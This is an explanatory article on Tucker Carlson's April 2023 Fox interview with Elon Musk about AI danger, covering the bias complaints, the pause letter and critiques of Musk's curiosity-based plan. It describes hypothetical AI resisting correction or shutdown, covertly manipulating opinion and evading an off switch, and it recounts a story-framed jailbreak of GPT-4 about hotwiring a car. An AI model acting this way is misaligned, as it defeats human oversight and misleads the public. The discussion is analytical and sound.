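# Tucker Carlson's Fox News segments on the dangers of AI, spring 2023

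## Before the broadcasts: Carlson's programme and the AI debate in early 2023

"Tucker Carlson Tonight" was a weeknight opinion programme hosted by Tucker Carlson on Fox News, the American conservative cable channel. On 17 and 18 April 2023, Carlson broadcast a two-part interview with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and introduced it with a monologue on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous to humanity. The programme ended days later, and on 24 April Fox announced that Carlson and the network had "agreed to part ways", according to NewsGuard (2024), a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

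According to *How Tucker Carlson Reshaped Fox News — and Became Trump's Heir* (Confessore 2022), Carlson had spent years in less prominent cable slots before this show, which gained a central place in Fox's evening line-up within months of Donald Trump's victory in 2016. It ran at 8 pm Eastern and combined monologues with interviews, mostly of people who shared his politics. NewsGuard lists Senator Josh Hawley and the commentator Candace Owens among his typical guests. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists, says in *Tucker Carlson* that he brought "great replacement" conspiracy propaganda to more people than any recent extremist had before him. He also hosted "Tucker Carlson Today", a longer interview show on the streaming service Fox Nation.

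The usual figure for Carlson's audience in March 2023 is 3.3 million, which The Western Journal's *Elon Musk and Tucker Carlson Are Uniting for a Nationally Televised 'Event'* took from the trade site The Wrap. According to Adweek, the ratings company Nielsen counted an average of 3,251,000 viewers over 18 telecasts, which rounds to the same figure and was the most for any cable news programme that month. Fox's panel show "The Five", which had held first place for eleven months, came second with 3,058,000. CNN's programme in the same hour averaged 635,000. For the week of 27 March, Adweek put Carlson's audience slightly higher, at 3.36 million. Nielsen's figures cover people who watched live or later the same day, so they leave out clips passed around online. Only 421,000 of the March viewers, about one in eight, were between 25 and 54, the ages advertisers care about most, and most of the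 rest were presumably older.

### ChatGPT and the vocabulary of the debate

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies to users' typed questions and requests. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts how a passage continues and is adjusted slightly after each wrong prediction. It eventually learns to continue almost any text plausibly, but this doesn't make it a pleasant assistant. *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (Albergotti, 2023) explains that OpenAI therefore hired people to converse with the model and grade its answers. OpenAI then trained the model further towards the answers they liked. Engineers do not write the individual replies, and they cannot always explain why the model gave a particular one.

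In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that also powered the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot both wrote fluently and made things up. The Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) recounts how ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor, Jonathan Turley, of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. When the Post put the same question to Bing's chatbot, it repeated the false accusation.

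Even people who didn't think these programs very clever could worry that their successors would reach superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. An AI might act on aims of its own, and people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off, which writers on the subject call loss of control. The danger grows with ability. If a weak program pursues the wrong thing, its makers notice and fix it. A program that can outplan its makers might block the fix, because being corrected or shut down would interfere with its goal. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. *Connections with Evan Dawson*, a public-radio talk show on WXXI, described it more plainly as aligning AI values with human ones.

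### The bias complaint

The political side of the AI debate reached Fox viewers first that winter. On 1 February 2023 a Twitter user showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem about Trump's positive attributes and then producing one about President Joe Biden. The tweet drew 29 million views, and Musk replied that it was "a serious concern". He had already tweeted in December 2022 about the danger of training AI to be "woke", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson AI Could ‘Absolutely’ Take Control Of Civilization*.

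Laura Ingraham, whose Fox programme followed two hours after Carlson's and averaged just under two million viewers in March, ran much the same test on air, according to The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias*. ChatGPT responded to a request for a poem admiring Trump by saying it had no capacity for opinions or feelings about any specific person, but it praised Biden when asked, with a line about "a leader with a heart of gold". Ingraham told viewers of a growing concern that people were manipulating ChatGPT into "simply another tool of the Left". Other conservatives posted examples of the chatbot refusing requests about climate change and gender identity. In one widely shared exchange, which The Washington Times (2023) mentions, it refused to utter a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation.

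Some commentators pointed out that they had got a Trump poem out of ChatGPT with slightly different wording. That is a fair objection to Ingraham's test, since a chatbot's answers shift with small changes in the request, and one pair of requests is a very small sample. But if a user has to hunt for the right wording to get praise of one politician and not of the other, the chatbot is still treating them differently. A conclusive test would need many wordings, each tried many times for both men.

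Albergotti separates two accusations that critics often combined: that OpenAI's staff had installed refusals on purpose, and that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. People at OpenAI told him that there had never been a rule about Trump and that they couldn't explain the refusal themselves. His own guess was that the human graders had marked down inflammatory answers of every kind, and that so much of the internet's writing about Trump is vitriolic that the model had learned to associate the name with such answers. The conservative commentator Alexander Zubatov, who had been trying out the chatbot since its release, was not convinced, because some of its disclaimers looked "hard coded" to him. Insiders have an interest in the innocent explanation, but it fits how the training works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not deny that there was something to fix. He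 tweeted that the company was trying to make the default settings more neutral and that this would take time.

### The pause letter and the Time article

A second, different kind of complaint came on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on "giant AI experiments". The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The laboratories and independent experts would use that time to write shared safety rules for the design of advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. If the companies did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

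In text that Fox News quoted, the letter's signatories called for a step back from the "dangerous race" to ever-larger and less predictable models, not a pause on AI development in general. Existing products, including ChatGPT, could have stayed on the market. People often remember the letter as a call to halt AI altogether, and even CJR described it as a moratorium on "further AI development".

Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, which had more than twenty thousand signatures by mid-April. CJR noted that Musk's foundation had supplied more than eighty per cent of the institute's operating budget, and that he was reportedly amassing servers to build his own language model. The companies did not stop, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, Fortune).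 Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter but did not think it was "the optimal way to address it". He said OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who had warned about AI for years. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whose work the letter cited, complained that it misrepresented her research, which deals with how existing institutions can misuse language models and has nothing to do with superhuman machines. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that the letter made present harms harder to tackle. Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, made a practical objection: research was going on all over the world, and no one had a button that would stop the dangerous part while letting the safe part run. And Brian Merchant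 of the Los Angeles Times suspected that apocalyptic talk was good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable. (Merchant's point may explain why a company would talk that way. It has no bearing on whether the danger is real.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter was far too mild. He had worked on the dangers of AI for more than twenty years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. On 29 March 2023 he published an article in Time magazine explaining why he had not signed. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly capable AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He thought a six-month pause would not change that, because nobody knew how to align such a system or was close to knowing.

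He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Companies would have to shut down the large clusters of specialised chips they use for training. States would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every such chip sold. They would enforce these rules even against countries that had not agreed to them, if necessary by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. Fox News Radio, which interviewed him that year, told its listeners that he believed a "shooting war" might be needed to stop a country that refused. In the article he put it slightly differently, asking governments to fear a conflict between nations less than a breach of the ban. Both versions went much further than the pause letter, whose signatories asked for a six-month pause and did not mention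 force.

The *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Jones, 2023) listed Fox among the outlets that had covered the letter. So a Fox viewer in early April could have heard both that chatbots were too left-wing and that their successors might kill everybody. The two complaints aren't obviously related, since an AI could escape control without being biased, or be biased but otherwise harmless.

### What Carlson had already said

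Carlson had discussed automation as a threat to jobs since the first weeks of his programme. PJ Media's *Demonizing Driverless Cars* (2017) recounts that in January 2017 he pressed Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, on what would happen to the millions of people who drove for a living once vehicles could drive themselves. Ducey largely dodged the question. Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering whom Carlson had asked earlier, admitted that he had no good answer. At that stage Carlson took care to say that he favoured technological progress. He was blunter before the firefighters' union, apparently later the same year. The North State Journal reported that he called the coming job losses "a social disaster waiting to happen" and said that Trump should ban self-driving trucks.

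The best-known version dates from 2018, when Carlson appeared on the podcast of Ben Shapiro, a free-market conservative. Shapiro asked whether he would restrict driverless trucks to preserve drivers' jobs. "Are you joking? In a second," Carlson answered, according to the transcript in Savage's *AI propaganda strikes again*. He said that as president he would have the Department of Transportation keep such trucks off the roads entirely, because driving was the most common job for American men with a high-school education. In the summary by 94.5 WFLA (2023), a Florida talk-radio station, he argued that putting ten million men out of work would damage their families for generations. Carlson assumed that the trucks would work, and he objected to their effect on drivers and their families.

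The numbers are less certain than Carlson made them sound. The North State Journal put the country's professional truck drivers at about 3.5 million, and reached 8 million only by counting everybody the industry employed. Savage cites the technology writer Cory Doctorow's objection that the official category of drivers includes many people in delivery vans, who are hard to replace because somebody still has to carry the parcel to the door. Doctorow adds that long-haul trucking is already so precarious and badly paid that automating it would make little economic difference. That last argument seems weak, since a poorly paid driver who loses his job is hardly better off than a well-paid one who does. But the objection does considerably reduce the scale of the disaster Carlson described.

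In March 2022, "Tucker Carlson Today" had the author James Poulos on to discuss a "digital apocalypse", in the phrase of the episode list on The Roku Channel's *Tucker Carlson Today*. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who had published *Our Final Invention*, a book on AI and the end of the human era, in 2013, was interviewed in May. Clips of his interview appear to have aired on 25 May, and the full version appears to have come out on 26 May. The Washington Examiner's *Humans must create ‘friendly’ machines as artificial intelligence gets smarter, author says* has the clips airing on a Wednesday night and the full conversation due on Fox Nation the next morning. Duke (2022), written on Monday 30 May, places the full version on the previous Thursday. Roku's list, however, dates the episode a day earlier.

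The New American's *Will It Spell Man’s Doom When AI Starts Creating AI?* quotes Carlson introducing the clips on his evening programme. He said that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, claimed to have built an AI that "exceeds the capacity of human beings", and that its top scientists had declared, "The game is over." His account was wrong, or at least badly garbled. DeepMind had announced no system that surpassed people in general. "The game is over" matches a tweet from that month by one DeepMind researcher, Nando de Freitas, who meant that reaching human-level AI was now mostly a matter of making models bigger and better.

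Barrat's own argument was more careful. He told Carlson that AI was overtaking people at one skill after another and would sooner or later overtake them at AI research. AI would then build better AI, which would build better AI again, at a pace set by machines. This is the "intelligence explosion", an old idea in the field. Human intelligence would stay where it was, so people had to make the machines "friendly" first. Carlson closed the segment by asking, "How do you make machines friendly, especially when they're smarter ..." His question, asked nearly a year before the Musk interview, is a decent layman's statement of the alignment problem.

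Carlson returned to the subject in June 2022, when he interviewed Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had put on leave, who believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Wallace reports in *A suspended Google engineer who believes the company's AI chatbot is sentient* that Carlson pressed Lemoine on whether the machine could escape human control and turn on people. Lemoine thought this was the wrong way to look at it and compared LaMDA to a child, saying that any child might grow up to do bad things. Google said there was no evidence that the program was sentient.

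Searches turn up no Carlson segment on AI between January and mid-April 2023, when ChatGPT was getting wide attention, and none of the 2023 titles in DirecTV's *Tucker Carlson Today* listing is plainly about it. He may well have mentioned the subject, since many remarks on an hour-long nightly show are never written down. On 4 April, 94.5 WFLA reported that the clip of his old exchange with Shapiro was circulating again on right-wing Twitter, where some users called Carlson a hypocrite for denouncing socialism every night while wanting the government to ban driverless trucks. The station's writer, Grant Allen, would once have sided with Shapiro but now agreed with Carlson.

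## The broadcasts of 17 and 18 April 2023: what Carlson and Musk claimed

Carlson recorded the interview in a Los Angeles hotel room on Thursday 13 April, according to a photo caption in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Fox released a preview the next day and scheduled the two parts for 17 and 18 April. Fox News reported that in the preview Musk called AI "more dangerous" than badly maintained aircraft or badly built cars because it could destroy civilisation.

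The two men also talked at length about Twitter. Musk said he was running the company with about a fifth of its former staff. He said government agencies had "full access" to activity there, including private messages, according to Newsio (2023), which carried CNBC's report. Bateman (2023), writing for UnHerd, adds that Musk criticised Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for spending $400 million on voter-turnout campaigns that Musk considered a front for funding the Democrats. Viewers therefore heard the warnings about AI during a conversation about technology companies' political loyalties.

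### Carlson's own claims

On Monday morning Carlson promoted the interview on "Fox & Friends", the network's breakfast show. "This is as dangerous as nuclear weapons," he said, according to Fox News. He was most likely passing on Musk's view, and he did nothing to distance himself from it. His previous sentence began "But his position has never changed", referring to Musk, and Carlson didn't signal whether he was still describing that position. In his monologue that evening, he attributed the comparison to Musk, who sees a threat perhaps even worse than thermonuclear weapons. That phrasing isn't Carlson's own, because it comes from a reworded copy of the monologue on the blog technewertoday.

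Carlson next made a point of his own on "Fox & Friends". He said AI could become autonomous and "turn us all into slaves", but "the deeper problem" was that it would also "control our understanding of reality" dishonestly, because somebody could program it "to lie to us for political effect". He called this an attack on democracy and thought it could affect elections. He may have got some of this from Musk, who had already told him during the recording that companies were training AI to lie.

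In his monologue, Carlson blamed OpenAI. According to technewertoday's account, he said it began as a non-profit that would make AI accessible to everyone, which would reduce the chance of anybody using it for bad ends. He said Musk then became busy with SpaceX and Tesla and lost some of his control, and that OpenAI had since become a commercial company backed by Microsoft and controlled "to some degree" by the Democratic Party.

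Several of Carlson's factual statements were wrong. He told the breakfast audience that ChatGPT was now "a commercial product owned by Microsoft and Google". OpenAI made ChatGPT, Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI, and Google was a competitor, as the news report *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* (2023) explains. Musk had described the industry correctly in the interview Carlson had just recorded, with OpenAI and Microsoft on one side and Google and DeepMind on the other. Musk did think that Microsoft had "a very strong say" in OpenAI and might even control it, so Carlson's mistake about Microsoft is more understandable than his mistake about Google.

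Carlson also said that Musk had helped fund ChatGPT in order to "control it", and that it was "taken away from him". *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a non-profit and left in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work. ChatGPT came out nearly five years later. Other accounts mention a power struggle before he left, so "taken away" may well be how Musk felt. He later sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of straying from the non-profit mission and enriching themselves, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Carlson's monologue, which described Musk as busy and letting the project slip, is closer to Musk's stated reason for leaving than what Carlson said at breakfast.

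The reworded monologue contains no evidence that the Democratic Party ran OpenAI. Even if ChatGPT's answers did lean left, that wouldn't show party control. Evidence of control would be money from the party, board seats or instructions to the company.

### Part one: losing control, and regulating in time

In part one, Carlson took the role of a layman and Musk did most of the talking. According to a Fox report carried by the Observer-Reporter, Musk pointed out that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, whose only advantage is intelligence. He argued that a machine much smarter than the smartest person would take that advantage away. He called the arrival of such a machine "the singularity", by analogy with a black hole, because nobody knows what happens after it.

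That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell anyone what will happen. Musk still made a prediction when Carlson asked whether AI could really "take control and reach a point where you couldn't turn it off", and make people's decisions for them. "Yeah, absolutely," Musk replied, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's transcription. He went further, according to NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’*, and said that this was "definitely where things are headed". It is unclear how he could be so sure of the direction if nobody can see past the singularity.

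Musk was more careful about the odds of a catastrophe. He said the probability was "non-trivial", however small people thought it was, and the result would be "civilizational destruction". (NTD and the Western Standard, a Canadian news site, both quote him as calling AI "perhaps" more dangerous than bad aircraft or cars. Fox's own articles omit the word.) His argument depends on the size of the loss. A badly designed airliner might kill a few hundred people before the authorities ground it, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million deaths on average. But if the chance is one in a trillion, the average is less than a hundredth of a death. The argument therefore requires a reason to think the probability is closer to the first figure than to the second, and calling it "non-trivial" asserts this without giving a reason.

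Musk argued for regulation because of the danger of losing control of AI. He said that if governments waited until "something terrible has happened", it might be too late, because "the AI may be in control at that point". This is convincing if the first serious accident is one that nobody can recover from. If smaller accidents come first, governments could learn from them, as they did from plane crashes. But they would have to recognise those accidents as warnings and act on them, and Musk's argument is a decent reason not to count on that.

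Musk admitted that he was an odd person to be asking for rules. He told Carlson that the regulations for a production car would fill the room they were sitting in, and that a rocket launch needs approval from half a dozen or more federal agencies. He found this arduous, but he thought somebody should oversee AI the way the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft. Over the weekend he had tweeted that he had used his only private meeting with President Obama to argue for AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX.

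The agency Musk described would first seek "insight into AI", then ask the industry for its opinion, and then propose rules, which he expected the major companies to accept gradually. This is a mild proposal for a danger that could end civilisation. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft whether or not its manufacturer agrees, but Musk described no similar power over a company that rejects the rules. He also set no deadline, although his argument was that the rules had to come early.

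Carlson pressed Musk on what was frightening about a program that writes songs and college papers. Musk answered that a superintelligent AI could write extremely well, constantly work out what persuades people, and then go onto Twitter and Facebook and push public opinion in a very bad direction. "How would we even know?" he asked, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity*.

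Musk saw the beginnings of this in existing chatbots. He said companies were "training the AI to lie" by having it comment on some things, keep quiet about others, and not say what the data supported. He called political correctness another way of being untruthful. *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) quotes him as saying that one "path to AI dystopia" was to train AI to be deceptive.

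Musk was conflating bias with lying. A chatbot that declines to write a poem about Trump may be treating him unfairly, but it hasn't said anything false. Rewarding a model for answers people like does create a related safety problem, though. The model may learn to please people even when its own information contradicts what it tells them, and they may later need it to tell them honestly what it is doing. As a remedy, Musk said he would build TruthGPT, a truth-seeking AI, as a "third option" alongside OpenAI and Google.

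### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk traced OpenAI's existence to the end of his friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page. He said he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto, where they had long discussions about AI safety. According to Futurism's transcription, Musk said Page wanted superintelligence, "basically a digital god", as soon as possible. When Musk argued for protecting humanity, he said, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told Carlson that he "wasn't the only one there" when Page said it.

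Musk called this the last straw. Google had bought DeepMind by then, and he estimated that the two companies had about three quarters of the world's AI talent, so he helped set up OpenAI as a counterweight. Page "got very upset with me about OpenAI", he said, and the two men had not talked in years, according to Business Insider.

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also described Page accusing Musk of being speciesist, during a long argument at a party, so Musk didn't invent the story for television. Tegmark is not a neutral witness, since his institute has taken Musk's money, but he gives more of Page's reasoning. Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let it develop freely. That view may be reckless, but Page had an argument for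 it, whereas Musk's "digital god" version makes him sound merely indifferent to people.

It is harder to establish whether Page took safety as lightly as Musk says, and Musk himself presented this to Carlson as his perception. Musk has at least been consistent about his own motive. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then he also thought that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the AI race.

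He seems to have returned to the subject in part two. Video Highlight's *Elon Musk*, a machine-written summary of a clip from that night (and so a weak source), describes him rejecting the idea that digital and biological consciousness deserve equal treatment and warning against building one's own "slave master".

### Part two: elections and the off switch

On 18 April, Carlson asked Musk how AI would affect democracy. According to *Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023), Musk answered that even if AI had no will of its own, people would very likely use it as a tool in elections. If it was smart enough, he asked, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?" He thought the technology was already good enough to matter. He said most people could not write as well as ChatGPT, and nobody could write that well that fast, except possibly Shakespeare.

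Musk expected AI to be a "significant influence" on elections, but he was unsure whether people would end up using AI or AI would end up using them. This was milder than what Carlson had said on "Fox & Friends", where he spoke of deliberate lying for political effect.

The other main subject was what to do if an AI got out of control. Yudkowsky's article in Time had brought the bombing of data centres into public discussion three weeks earlier. Musk said he was not suggesting that anyone blow up the server centres "right now". "You don't have to blow it up, you can just cut the power," he said, and he thought it might be wise for the government to have a way to do that. Business Insider quoted him as describing a case where companies had "lost control of some super AI". If the administrators' passwords stopped working and software commands failed, he said, people would want "some kind of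 hardware off switch". He admitted that he had no precise answer.

The shutdown plan depends on an assumption included in Video Highlight's summary, that the most powerful AI would run in a limited number of data centres. That was reasonable in 2023, when the largest models needed thousands of specialised chips. But the plan also requires that the AI hasn't copied itself elsewhere, and that the centre is in a country whose government will act, since Washington can't shut down a data centre abroad.

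An off switch also depends on somebody noticing that an AI is out of control and deciding to cut the power. If an AI could manipulate public opinion without anyone knowing, as Musk feared, it could presumably also persuade people that nothing was wrong. An off switch is still worth having, because it is a small burden compared with the danger Musk described and would work against a clumsy system that people catch early. It would be least useful against a superintelligence, the case that worried him most.

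Part two averaged 3.223 million viewers, the most for any of Carlson's shows that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tucker Carlson’s final episodes trailed only NBA playoff games* (2023). His last show, on Friday 21 April, drew the fewest, 2.646 million, so part one's audience was between the two. Fox News attributed the 8 pm hour's April average of 3.055 million to the Musk interview and another with Trump, which is generous, since the March average was higher. Carlson had averaged 3.39 million in the week before the Musk interview, according to Adweek, more than either Musk episode drew. Clips online may have reached many more people. There seems to be no record of another AI segment in Carlson's three remaining shows.

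### Two dangers and their remedies

Over the two nights, viewers heard warnings about an AI that nobody controls and about one that their political opponents control. These dangers are easy to confuse because both involve a program that can persuade millions of people, which would help a party win an election and would also help an AI that had aims of its own. Training a model to deceive the public is bad on either view, since a model that has learned to mislead users may also be harder for its makers to check. Either danger is also a reason to worry about a few companies racing each other without outside oversight.

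The two problems need different remedies. If engineers solved alignment completely, so that an AI did exactly what its owners wanted, loss of control would no longer be a danger. But Carlson's "deeper problem" would be worse than before, because the AI would produce whatever propaganda its owners wanted. A company could also train all the political bias out of a chatbot and still lose control of its successor.

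Musk called for oversight of AI and announced a new competitor, TruthGPT, in the same interview. Another chatbot, built by people with different politics, might have made it harder for one political side to control the information. But it was also likely to increase the risk of losing control of AI, because each additional company in the race gives the others a reason to hurry.

Openness raises the same conflict. In his monologue, Carlson treated OpenAI's original plan to make AI accessible to everyone as a protection against misuse. Open access does make it harder for one party to monopolise the technology. But if anyone can download a model and run it at home, cutting the power to a few server centres won't stop it.

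Government power is the most awkward case, at least for a Fox audience in April 2023, when Joe Biden was president. If the Democratic Party already had some control over OpenAI, as Carlson said, a new federal agency that wrote the rules for AI and could cut off its electricity would have given a Democratic administration more control over AI. Carlson isn't on record as having raised this problem with Musk. Congress could avoid the problem by making the agency independent of the president and limiting it to testing for dangerous abilities, with no say over political content.

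Musk asked for the agency and for emergency authority to cut electricity. He had signed the pause letter in March, but press accounts of the two broadcasts don't mention him repeating its call for a halt. Carlson isn't on record as having asked for any law to restrain AI, though he had once been ready to ban driverless trucks and now warned that AI might enslave people or lie to them about the world. When he talked about putting "the brakes" on AI, he was describing Musk's position. In his monologue he asked what people should do about the danger and left the answer to Musk.

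## How AI-safety writers and the technology press reacted in 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, expects the technology to kill everyone if companies carry on as they are. He covered Carlson's interview with Musk in a few paragraphs of that week's issue and hardly mentioned Carlson, casting him as the "straight man" who knows nothing about the subject and lets Musk talk.

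Mowshowitz had more sympathy for Musk, and concluded from the Larry Page story that Page didn't care about the risk to people. That conclusion goes too far if Tegmark's account is right. Mowshowitz said he could understand why Musk had reacted by founding OpenAI, though he also called that "the worst possible thing".

He had explained the phrase in *AI #2* in early March, after reports that Musk was approaching researchers about a rival to ChatGPT. Mowshowitz argued that someone who believes AI could destroy everything of value, and that building it faster makes this more likely, should not set up a company to build it as fast as possible. He wrote that a single company had been dominant until OpenAI started a race, and that Musk now wanted to do the same thing again because ChatGPT was "too woke". Mowshowitz agreed that some of the chatbot's safeguards were dumb and rather biased, but he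 thought this was a terrible reason to start another lab. His one consolation was that Google and Microsoft were already racing, so a latecomer with less money might not make much difference.

Some people in AI safety later thought Musk's company might be useful as a backup if the more careful laboratories failed one after another. A backup would help only if it was careful too, and the company's safety plan was the one Musk had outlined to Carlson.

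### An AI that finds people interesting

According to Fox News, Musk argued for TruthGPT by telling Carlson that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate people, because they are "an interesting part of the universe". He seems to reason that such an AI would have a reason to leave people alive because they are more interesting than most of the universe, and anyone who wants to understand a thing has a reason not to destroy it. The argument also assumes that engineers can build an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe.

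Musk gave a fuller version that July, when he launched the company xAI and discussed it for nearly two hours in a live audio session on Twitter. According to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, he said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together. He said he preferred curiosity to moral rules because anybody who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality it will be. He also said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, and that curiosity was the best he could come up with.

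In April, Mowshowitz objected that human flourishing won't be the most interesting possible arrangement of the atoms in the solar system, let alone the universe. People are surely more interesting than Mars, but Musk's comparison was the wrong one because a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between the two as they are now. It could take both apart and build something it found more interesting than either. It might leave Earth alone and use matter from elsewhere, such as Jupiter, but curiosity doesn't guarantee that. One of Mowshowitz's readers compared humanity to mice living where somebody wants to build a chip factory, since the builders may find the mice fascinating and still build there.

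Carlson offered Musk some support on air. By Mowshowitz's account, he said that people don't wipe out chimpanzees because people have souls. Mowshowitz remarked drily that Musk was making some sense if that was the standard. Taken seriously, Carlson's remark hurts Musk's case, because a machine without a soul would then have nothing to stop it from wiping out people, however curious it was.

Mowshowitz also noticed that the plan suited Page better than it suited Musk. An AI that fills the universe with interesting things might make something valuable after people are gone. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten welcomed roughly this outcome, arguing that if recognisable humans were still repeating 21st-century lives in a million years, it would be boring and disastrous, and no better than a universe full of paperclips. This is a coherent view, but it gives up on what Musk was trying to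 protect, and he says he broke with Page over exactly that. (By 2026, Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thought Musk himself no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survived.)

Even an AI that kept people alive because it found them interesting might not be kind to them. Shin brings up "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people and tortures them for entertainment, or possibly revenge.

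### Scott Alexander's critique

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued against Musk's plan to build a maximally curious AI in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, published on 17 July 2023. He said he felt "deep affection" for the plan, and he shared Musk's discomfort about installing one culture's morality in an AI, partly because doing so might end moral progress for good. But he thought that nobody could build a maximally curious AI on purpose, and that succeeding would be a disaster.

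Alexander first described how a curious AI could be disastrous for humans. Scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also get bored. Researchers have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments like testing how long rats struggle in water. An intact human society may also be an inefficient way to study people, so the AI could dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles, and run simulations from then on.

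His other objection, which applies to every AI company, is that many different aims can earn a model the same rewards during training. Suppose Musk rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and it goes off to find Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It would pass every test, but it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system would satisfy that aim, because there would be no atoms left to be wrong about. Or it might value complexity by some mathematical measure on which random noise scores higher than people. Nobody could tell these aims apart from the intended one until the AI was powerful enough to act on them.

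The most useful reply came from a reader who proposed defining curiosity differently, by rewarding the AI for improving its predictions. The AI would then gain nothing from noise, which it never gets better at predicting, or from trivial things, which it already predicts correctly. It would have a reason to keep puzzling things around, since it would lose future rewards by destroying them. This solves the noise example and probably the empty solar system, but not the fruit fly example, because experiments on captives also improve predictions. The reader conceded that the AI might also build a more powerful successor just to supply it with harder puzzles. The proposal also assumes that training would install this exact definition, which Alexander said nobody knew how to do.

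Alexander wanted companies to work on AI that follows orders. He pointed out that a maximally curious AI might prefer to study insects. Office workers can use an obedient model now, so its makers would find some of its faults before it became dangerous. They might also be able to ask a slightly superhuman one for help with alignment. OpenAI was planning something similar that month. It had promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment, including work on an automated researcher of roughly human ability, according to the AI-safety newsletter *AISN #14*.

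Alexander's best argument for obedience is that it lets people correct their mistakes. If Musk has an obedient AI, he can order it to be curious, and if it starts vivisecting people, he can order it to stop. If he makes curiosity its basic aim instead, he can't undo that. The drawback is that an obedient AI will also lie when its owner tells it to, which was Carlson's "deeper problem". Alexander hoped that many people would have their own AIs and give them different orders, much as people have different goals now, though many of them might then order their AIs to lie.

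Musk also distrusted moral training because he thought that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into the opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil double in Nintendo's Mario games. The idea is that a model that has learned to represent a character has learned most of what it needs to represent that character's opposite. Alexander saw little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and in his experience it refused to praise Hitler and never suddenly quoted *Mein Kampf*.

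A commenter answered with an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 a story about a helpful AI gagged by a greedy corporation. A mother asks the AI how to hotwire a car to save her child's life, and it refuses. Then a cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory, and she asks again. GPT-4 wrote out the answer. So training a model to refuse doesn't remove its ability to do the forbidden thing, and a clever user can still get it to do it. But the commenter himself called this a risk of misuse, which is different from a model turning evil by itself. The experiment also doesn't support the case for curiosity, since a maximally curious AI would have an opposite too. Alexander imagined that opposite as an AI that sterilised the Earth because it loved boring moon dust.

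Another reader thought the details of Musk's approach mattered less than his need to "STOP FOUNDING RIVAL AGI COMPANIES, like, two AGI companies ago". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI at least as capable as a person in every area.) Someone replied that Musk would presumably have liked to stop after founding OpenAI, but that it had betrayed its founding principles.

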